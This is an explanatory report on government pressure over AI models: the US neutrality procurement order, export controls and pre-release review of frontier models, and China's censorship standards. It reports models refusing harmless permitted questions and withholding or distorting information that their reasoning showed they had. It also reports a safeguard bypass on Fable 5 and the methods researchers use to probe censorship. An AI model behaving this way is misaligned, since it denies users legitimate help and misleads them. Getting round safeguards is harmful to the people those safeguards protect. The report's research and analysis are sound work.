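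Automated graders don't settle the matter either, since two models can agree because they share blind spots learned from similar text. In Anthropic's test, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgments about even-handedness, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4, the lowest scorer. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

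The order's principles of truthfulness and neutrality can conflict. If a user asks whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, the truthful answer is no. Giving equal weight to both sides would look more neutral but be less accurate. OpenAI tries to handle this by penalising one-sided answers only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints, but somebody has to decide which viewpoints qualify. An agency with a secret benchmark could probably pass or fail most models by choosing the questions.

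### Can a purchase shape what everyone else hears?

As a buyer, the government has a good argument for the order. It can choose software that suits its work, and a civil servant who asks for a summary of the evidence shouldn't get an argument for one side. The order gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which matches a fault that led Google to suspend Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024. The Post's results also support the complaint that chatbots lean left. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, and it allows vendors different ways to comply.

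Critics answer that the order is not neutral, because it singles out one side's ideas as dogma. Brookings asked what freedom from DEI would mean in practice, since it surely couldn't require a model to favour discrimination. George Washington University procurement law teacher Jessica Tillipman called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". A vague rule about opinions is worse than a vague rule about something like encryption, because a cautious company will avoid anything that might annoy the officials who interpret it.

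The constitutional problem arises because a developer may train one model and sell it to everyone. A commentary carried by techyes argued that the administration was using federal money to change chatbots for companies and ordinary people as well. The Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in a 2013 case about a requirement that organisations receiving government HIV/AIDS money adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The court held that the government could decide what its money paid for but couldn't use it to control what the organisations said outside the programme.

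On that reasoning, an agency could safely require a neutral system prompt on the copy of a model its staff use. A requirement that the developer retrain the model the public uses would be harder to defend. The order is closer to the second kind of requirement, since it requires agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" its principles. GSA's final clause also mentions training, though "reasonable efforts" may allow a vendor to make the changes only in a government version. Several developers already sell government versions, which makes it easier to keep government changes out of the public model, but a company might find it cheaper to change the model for everyone.

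A developer would also have to show that the First Amendment protects what it trains a model to say. In 2024 the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show, and that a state can't override those choices to create its preferred balance of opinion. Training a chatbot to treat politics in a certain way looks similar, and is arguably more expressive because the company shapes the words themselves. But no person chooses each answer, and in May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

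The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic could make such a challenge harder, because the government would surely argue that a vendor refusing a neutrality clause, like Anthropic, was only refusing a contract term. The vendor could answer that this term, unlike the Pentagon's, is about the content of speech. Officials who only urge companies to change their models have a stronger legal position, as long as they don't threaten the companies.

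### Has anyone paid a price?

No vendor is publicly known to have lost a contract for breaking the two principles. This is weak evidence that all of them complied, because an agency can reject a bid without announcing why, and GSA's final clause began applying to new contracts only in October 2026. Trump called Anthropic "woke" when he ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but the dispute was over the military's use of the model, not its answers about politics.

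GSA's deal with xAI was an early test of how seriously the government took neutrality. GSA signed it two months after both Grok's antisemitic posts and the order. The budget office hadn't yet issued its guidance, so GSA had no detailed rules to apply. But the order already required agencies to buy only truthful and neutral models, and Grok's public failures were at least as bad as the ones Trump had complained about.

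Palantir, whose AI platform runs other companies' models, came closest to open defiance. It urged GSA to withdraw the June draft, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to issue a rule for the whole government and that a platform company shouldn't be held responsible for models it doesn't control. Will reported that some companies warned they might seek government work outside GSA's contracts. The companies were objecting to liability and cost more than defending a right to decide what a model says about politics, and GSA could address much of that objection by rewording the draft.

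## What happened when Washington took control of who may use new models?

Before June 2026, the US government had mostly pressed developers to loosen their limits or change their models' answers. That month, it demanded that they restrict access to new models. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, which led the company to withdraw them from everyone, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Both companies objected but complied. By August, the government had a standing process for reviewing new models before release, though it has refused to publish the rules.

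### A voluntary review

The government was worried about hacking. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the announcement began the process that led to an executive order. In May Trump abandoned a draft that gave the government 90 days with a model before release. On 2 June he signed a version that gave it 30 days, Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

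Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get it early. They also choose those partners together with officials. A developer that wanted its partners to have a model on 1 March might give it to the government on 30 January, and the public would get it some time after the partners did.

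The order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limit applies only to that section. The order does not change agencies' other legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

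At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

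The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Boston. Anthropic therefore cut off access for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get information about software flaws. Anthropic disputed that this was serious, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such bypasses. It said developers would have to stop releasing new models if a narrow bypass justified recalling a product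 used by hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The government could reasonably have wanted a short pause, since it couldn't know at once how far the bypass went. It's harder to see why the restriction should depend on nationality, because an American criminal could exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign criminal could.

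### Does using a chatbot count as an export?

Export controls also apply to some things that never leave the country. If an American chip company shows controlled design files to an Iranian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to Iran, known as a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence.

The rule fits Anthropic's own staff fairly well, because a foreign engineer there might see the model's code or weights. It fits ordinary users badly, because it covers technology and source code, and a person who types a question into Claude receives an answer, not the model. The Commerce Department has generally treated using an online service as different from receiving the software behind it. The rule also normally exempts permanent residents of the United States, whereas Anthropic described an order covering "any foreign national".

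The government had some arguments for the order. A 2018 law lets it control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, linked the order to concerns about such technologies. Officials could also argue that an answer explaining how to break into a computer system is itself controlled technology, though that would better justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking the whole model.

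Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the controls an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* and told AI companies to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

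No court is known to have ruled on the order, which lasted 18 days. Anthropic would probably have found the order harder to fight in court than the Pentagon's supply chain designation, because the 2018 law shields export decisions from most of the usual legal challenges to agency actions.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June, and four days later it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July. Officials stopped requiring a licence once Anthropic had made several promises about security, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

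Anthropic had also trained a new filter to block the technique described in Amazon's report. The company says the filter works in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When the filter blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead.

The company made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access:** it will give officials expanded access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
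- **Information:** it will quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- **Research:** it will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- **Common standards:** it will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years, and these commitments partly expanded that work. It described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Outsiders can't tell which of the new proposals it would have made if two of its best products had not been offline.

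### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

The government intervened earlier with OpenAI. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 companies the next day.

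Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the list.

OpenAI made clear it would have preferred a normal launch. Altman called the limited release "bad news", and the company wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking on the company's risk scale. It found bugs in the software behind two web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

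OpenAI added that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. So the request changed OpenAI's launch plan but was partly consistent with its own view of the risk.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened OpenAI, but officials had little need to, because Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch by OpenAI, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

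The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that the order against Anthropic was mainly revenge for its dispute with the Pentagon. Officials had no similar dispute with OpenAI and still restricted its model. Past hostility might explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request, but the timing might also explain it, because Fable 5 was already public.

### The unpublished rules

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not intend to publish it. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were briefed.

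According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, a developer would store the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. These requirements could slow a company that uses its newest model for research, but they would also address a gap. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that many earlier proposals had neglected companies' use of their own unreleased models.

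The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Developers of open models avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. Later in August, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that the administration was considering adding open models.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October, the government refused to release another 30 records, including the framework itself. It did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, The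 Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government had to describe the records it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that 28 of them were messages to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The government said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists. It seems that developers proposed customers and officials cleared them. These descriptions are better evidence of government selection than the anonymous reports from June, although they don't show whether officials ever rejected anyone.

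There are good reasons to keep the hacking test and the customer lists secret, but they don't apply to the basic rules, such as which models need a review and what happens if officials and a developer disagree. The only record the government cited on its legal authority was a draft of the executive order from May.

### Is this a licensing system?

The administration denies that it is. It points to the order's disclaimer, and no law punishes a developer for skipping the review. As Axios' *AI+ Government* put it, the White House says AI shouldn't be regulated while intervening in companies' affairs one at a time.

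Critics on the left and right say Washington's control over who may use new models is licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every later frontier model. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told readers to expect a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

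The government's own language supports the critics. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI also waited for approval before its broad launch.

For the most capable closed models, "de facto licensing" is a fair description of the system, because a developer that skips the review now knows the government can force its model offline within hours. The evidence is limited to one order and one request, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 without needing permission. The description would no longer fit if a developer released such a model without clearance and the government did not respond. The system also lacks the published criteria and appeal process that a licensing law would normally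 include.

The lack of rules also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. In May the James Madison Institute had warned that an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue could extract concessions. Neither abuse is known to have happened, though outsiders would struggle to detect either while the list of partners is secret.

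### Agreement on caution, disagreement on who decides

Much of what Washington wanted matched what the developers had already promised. Anthropic had let the US and British governments test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and had voluntarily restricted Mythos 5. It also supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a law set out a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress similarly wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

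The government overrode the developers' judgement about when a model was safe enough to release and who should have it. Anthropic thought Fable 5 was ready for the public, and OpenAI had planned an open launch. The order to Anthropic may also have made some people less safe, because the organisations using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost it for two weeks.

Complying was expensive for Anthropic but did not require it to abandon a safety commitment. These cases are therefore an easier test of developers' promises than the Pentagon's demands that Anthropic remove limits it considered necessary.

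The administration has since turned some of the industry's safety practices into promises to the White House. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described it as a continuation of self-regulation. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord isn't legally binding, but a developer that misses a deadline may soon need the same administration to approve its next model.

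## How do Chinese developers build Party content rules into their models?

China's internet regulator reviews any chatbot that could influence public opinion, and it cares a great deal about the chatbot's answers on politics. The US government reviews a few of the most capable models, mainly because they could help hackers. Chinese developers comply with their regulator's rules by filtering training text, training the model to refuse or to give approved answers, and blocking questions and answers on the live service. The amount of censorship varies too much between companies for the law alone to explain it.

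### The law and the filing process

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", a list of virtues promoted by the Communist Party, such as patriotism and harmony. It bans content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or harms "the nation's image". That last ban is broad enough to cover accurate criticism, which can also harm a country's image.

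An earlier draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, was stricter and required generated content to "reflect" core socialist values. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reported that the final version asked companies to take effective measures towards such goals rather than meet them in every case. This made the law possible to obey, since no developer can guarantee every answer a model gives. The final version also dropped a threat of fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

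Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model goes through a lighter process and registers with a local office. Companies had filed 64 services by December 2023 (Cui, 2025). By 31 October 2026, they had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the regulator's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filing has become routine, although the totals don't show how many applicants the regulator turned away or how many changed their models to pass.

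After launch, developers who find illegal content must stop it, correct the model with further training and report the content to the authorities. Regulators can suspend a service that refuses to make corrections. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), they may also take down services that never filed, especially those that have many users or produce illegal content.

### How a model passes or fails

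The law doesn't define an acceptable model, so developers look to a technical standard. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, wrote the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025. GB/T standards are recommended, but this one exists partly to support filing, so a developer would be unwise to ignore it.

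The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern the core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The developer writes three banks of questions and tests its model on a random sample from each. Suppose a model gets these results:

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Needed to pass | This model | Result |
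|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 (93%) | Pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 288 (96%) | Pass |
| Questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused | 24 refused (8%) | Fail |

The model fails because it is too cautious. To pass, the developer has to reduce the 24 wrong refusals to 15 or fewer while keeping correct refusals at 285 or more. The questions the model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so to pass it has to discuss China acceptably rather than refuse.

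The 90% test is fairly weak by itself. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 400 on the socialist values, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model could answer half of those unacceptably and still pass if it made no other mistakes. The refusal test is much harder to pass with so many failures on the values, because its bank covers only the values and discrimination, and the model must refuse 95% of the sample.

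Developers also have some leeway in how they report the results. Under the 2024 version, a company could assess itself or hire an outside firm. If it missed a requirement, it could explain why and say how it planned to comply. But company officers had to sign the report, and regulators don't rely on it alone. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, cite a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised teams from the regulator auditing models' answers to politically sensitive questions.

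DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 version of the standard they have to meet. Nobody outside the process knows whether these developers argued for looser rules. The 5% limit on wrong refusals would have suited them, since customers don't want a chatbot that keeps refusing to answer, but it also suits a government that wants people to hear official answers.

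### Where the rules enter a model

A developer can apply the rules before training starts. The standard requires it to sample each source of data and reject the whole source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer must then filter the data it keeps. At least 96% of items must be acceptable when people check a sample of 4,000 or more, and at least 98% when software checks a tenth or more of the data.

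Developers can next build in the rules during the training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. The standard suggests improving the model with the developer's bank of risky questions and with examples that people have labelled for safety. At least one reviewer must approve each safety example, while a spot check is enough for ordinary examples.

Finally, the developer can add filters to the running service. The standard calls for keyword lists or classifiers (smaller models that sort text into categories) to check what users type, and for staff to monitor the service. A keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. The 2024 version also called for services to consider suspending users who entered banned material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 version lets each company set its own limits.

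Filters are the quickest way to respond to a new scandal or protest, because adding a keyword takes minutes and retraining a model takes much longer. But a developer can't rely on them to pass the 90% test, which measures the model's output before filtering. The standard therefore pushes developers to build some of the censorship into the model itself.

### Telling a filter from a trained refusal

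When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can test whether a refusal comes from the model itself or from a filter on the company's hosted service. They ask the hosted service a question, then ask the same version of the model running on their own computers. If only the hosted service refuses, the cause is probably a filter. If both refuse, the company's filters can't be the whole cause, because the downloaded copy runs without them.

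It is harder to tell whether a downloaded model never learned a fact or learned to withhold it. Researchers look for signs that the model knows the fact, for example in its answers in another language or in the reasoning some models write before they answer.

The comparison can be unreliable if a third party hosts the model. Anzen Research, which audited the version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 released in July 2026, warned that some of its refusal figures partly reflected the hosting company's behaviour. Many studies also test models through a developer's API, where a refusal could come from a filter or from training.

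### What the filters block

The most detailed study of filters is by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they put 80 potentially sensitive questions to five hosted chatbots, in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each question five times. They also recorded the data passing between their browser and each company's servers, so they could see text that the web page hid. The table gives the number of questions, out of 80 in each language, that each service blocked at least once:

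| Service and model | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat (Lightning Mode) | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi (Kimi-1.0) | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V3) | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen (Qwen-2.5-Max) | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao (Doubao) | 3 | 5 | 6 |

All five services blocked some questions before answering and cut off some answers partway through. In one test, Qwen's server sent the model's complete answer to "Who is the leader of China?", which named Xi Jinping, but a filter hid it and the user saw only a content warning.

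Four of the services blocked a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 every time, in both forms of Chinese. The services blocked answers much less consistently. There were 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it did so in all five runs in only 29 of them. This inconsistency is to be expected, because a model words its answer differently each time and may not use a phrase that triggers the filter.

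Ablove and colleagues counted only blocking by filters, so their table would not include questions that Doubao's model had learned to refuse or evade. Doubao may therefore be more restricted than its low numbers suggest.

### What stays in the weights

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, also carries censorship in the model itself. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that this censorship persists when someone runs the downloaded weights privately. They collected English questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, removed any that one of three American models treated as harmful, and kept about 10,030 that R1 censored. Because they kept only questions that R1 censored, the total doesn't show how often R1 censors in normal use.

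R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these questions it skipped the reasoning, giving a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refusing outright in the other 2.7%. When asked for the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it answered that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times". I would expect a preference for stock statements from developers working to a standard that limits refusals, though the study doesn't establish that the standard was the reason.

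Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern in Chinese. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's API to ask R1 to comment on 646 topics from articles censored in China. Only 12 topics produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11%, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the Maui wildfires, had either problem.

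An answer can discuss a subject without repeating its keywords, so the 11% is a rough figure. But the result suggests that R1 often had relevant information and left it out, which gaps in its training data can't easily explain. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different languages and kinds of question, and the API may have added filters that the downloaded model lacks.

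When another developer trains a new model on a censored model's answers, a process called distillation, the censorship doesn't always carry over. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an open DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it replied that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

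### How Chinese models compare with American ones

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

- BaiChuan (2023): 60%
- DeepSeek (2025): about 36%
- Ernie Bot (2023): 32%
- ChatGLM (2023): 10%
- five versions of Llama and GPT (2023 and 2025): 0% to 2.8%

DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A reader who knows nothing about Liu is worse off with that answer than with a refusal, which at least shows that information is missing.

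The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed censorship among the dangers of using them. On politically sensitive questions, they gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In absolute terms, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

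The centre then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, on a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The Commerce Department is not a neutral judge of American companies' Chinese competitors, but university researchers with no such stake found the same general pattern.

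Party content rules also affect some answers on subjects unrelated to China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by the Central European think tank CEIAS, reports an experiment that tested models with questions about human rights, opposition groups and minorities in other countries. About a third of Kimi's answers on sensitive topics switched to Party messaging, as did about a quarter of DeepSeek's.

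### Could something other than the rules explain it?

The strongest alternative explanation to deliberate censorship by developers is that Chinese models learn from text that censors have already filtered. China has removed news of protests and dissidents from its internet for decades, so a developer could produce a model with large gaps in its knowledge without intending to censor anything.

Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English, reasoning that if Chinese source text were the main cause of the refusals, they should mostly appear in Chinese. All the models they compared refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology or different customers can't explain all of it either.

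This test is useful but not decisive, because a model can apply what it learned in one language to another. Source text could also more easily explain Kimi K2 Thinking's results, since its score was nearly four times as high in Chinese as in English. Moonshot might have caused that gap by training the model differently in each language, or the gap might have come from the texts the model learned from.

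Not every refusal is political. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also rejected about 83% of an existing set of prompts about the Chinese Communist Party, largely because the prompts asked for something dangerous. Counting those refusals as Party censorship would greatly exaggerate its extent. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but that some apparent refusals occurred because the models lacked information about the person.

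The release dates also suggest that the 2023 law may have raised refusal rates. ChatGLM, which had the lowest rate of the four Chinese models, was the only one released before the law took effect. But Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain the low rate, and a single model is weak evidence.

Filters are the best evidence of deliberate censorship. Gaps in training data might leave a model with little information about Xi Jinping, but they can't explain why a finished answer that names him is deleted. The regulator itself reported, after a campaign from April to July 2025, that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content. So although source text probably also affects models' answers, at least some developers have deliberately censored their products under official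 pressure.

### How much room do developers have?

Baidu's filters blocked at least 59 of the 80 questions in every language, while Doubao's blocked at most six in any language. Both developers work under the same law, so they must have considerable freedom in how they apply it, even if Doubao does more of its censoring inside the model.

Some services seem stricter than the written rules. The standard tells models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content and to answer all others, which would include a question about who leads China. Pan and Xu also describe DeepSeek refusing to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Developers have good reason to be overcautious, since refusing a tourist's harmless question is only a small embarrassment, while an answer about Mao that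 goes viral could lead the regulator to step in. The 5% limit on wrong refusals may not prevent this, because it applies to the model and a company can add stricter filters afterwards.

Other results look more like developers doing only what the law requires. The law covers services offered to the public in mainland China, and Kimi K2 Thinking is much less censored in the languages that most foreign customers use. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found that Chinese models aimed at international users differed from those aimed at domestic users. Developers who sell abroad have a commercial reason to censor less there.

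Chinese developers don't always limit their censorship to the users the law covers. When Ablove and colleagues repeated their tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, they found that questions blocked before answering in one place were also blocked in the others, except at Baidu, whose blocking was less consistent. The law's definition of its scope doesn't require this, but running one system for everyone is cheaper, and a company might worry that an answer given in Taipei would be seen in Beijing. DeepSeek went further by publishing the weights of R1, which censors answers on any computer that runs it, whether or not DeepSeek meant to export the rules.

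### How US demands compare

Chinese regulators can close a developer's service if it ignores the content rules, and they can refer serious cases for prosecution. Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI", by contrast, constrains only developers that want to sell to the federal government.

The Chinese rules also cover much more of the product. They apply to the training data, the model, the filters and the behaviour of users for every public service that could influence opinion, while the US order covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Both governments use vague terms, but China's demands are clearer in one respect, because a developer can count its refusals and compare them with a published threshold. US contracts now require "reasonable efforts", which have no such threshold. Even with China's numbers, someone still has to decide whether an answer harms the nation's image.

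American and Chinese developers differ most in what they can do if they object. No American company is known to have challenged the order in court, but the possibility that one could gives officials a reason to be careful. Chinese law does allow companies to sue government agencies over penalties, but a developer would be unlikely to win in courts the Party controls, and it would need the same regulator's approval for its next product. It has a better chance of changing a rule by helping to draft the standard, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did.

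## What security demands do Chinese developers meet?

The Chinese state publishes detailed content rules for chatbots, including the share of questions a model must refuse, but much less about what it wants from AI developers for national security. Since 2025, officials have restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff, discouraged the use of foreign chips, and made Meta give up a Chinese-founded start-up it had already bought. No Chinese frontier developer is known to have openly refused a security demand. China's armed forces clearly want to use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it is much less clear whether either company has helped them.

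### The duty to help intelligence agencies

Article 7 of the PRC's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate" with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". They must also keep secret what they know about that work. China Justice Observer summarises another provision, under which an intelligence agency may require any organisation to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation".

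People disagree about how far these duties reach. On the broad reading, which is common in Washington, DeepSeek would have to hand over users' chats or alter a model whenever an intelligence agency asked. On the narrow reading, which relies on the words "in accordance with the law", an agency would need a specific legal power before it could demand a particular thing. Article 7 also doesn't mention changing a product. The telecoms company Huawei has used a similar argument to defend itself abroad.

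The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it probably doesn't protect a developer much. A company that thought an agency had exceeded its powers would have little chance of winning in court, and it couldn't tell the public about the request.

The broad reading also overstates the law's scope, which is limited to intelligence work. That includes the work of the military's intelligence branches, which report to the Central Military Commission, according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*. But an army unit that wants software to steer drones is buying equipment, and Article 7 doesn't obviously oblige anyone to sell it.

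### Pressure without paperwork

Officials have less formal ways to reach a company. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a branch in any firm with at least three Party members, and state funds hold small stakes in some technology companies. Officials could use either channel to pass on their wishes without leaving a public record, but there is little public evidence of how they use them at AI developers.

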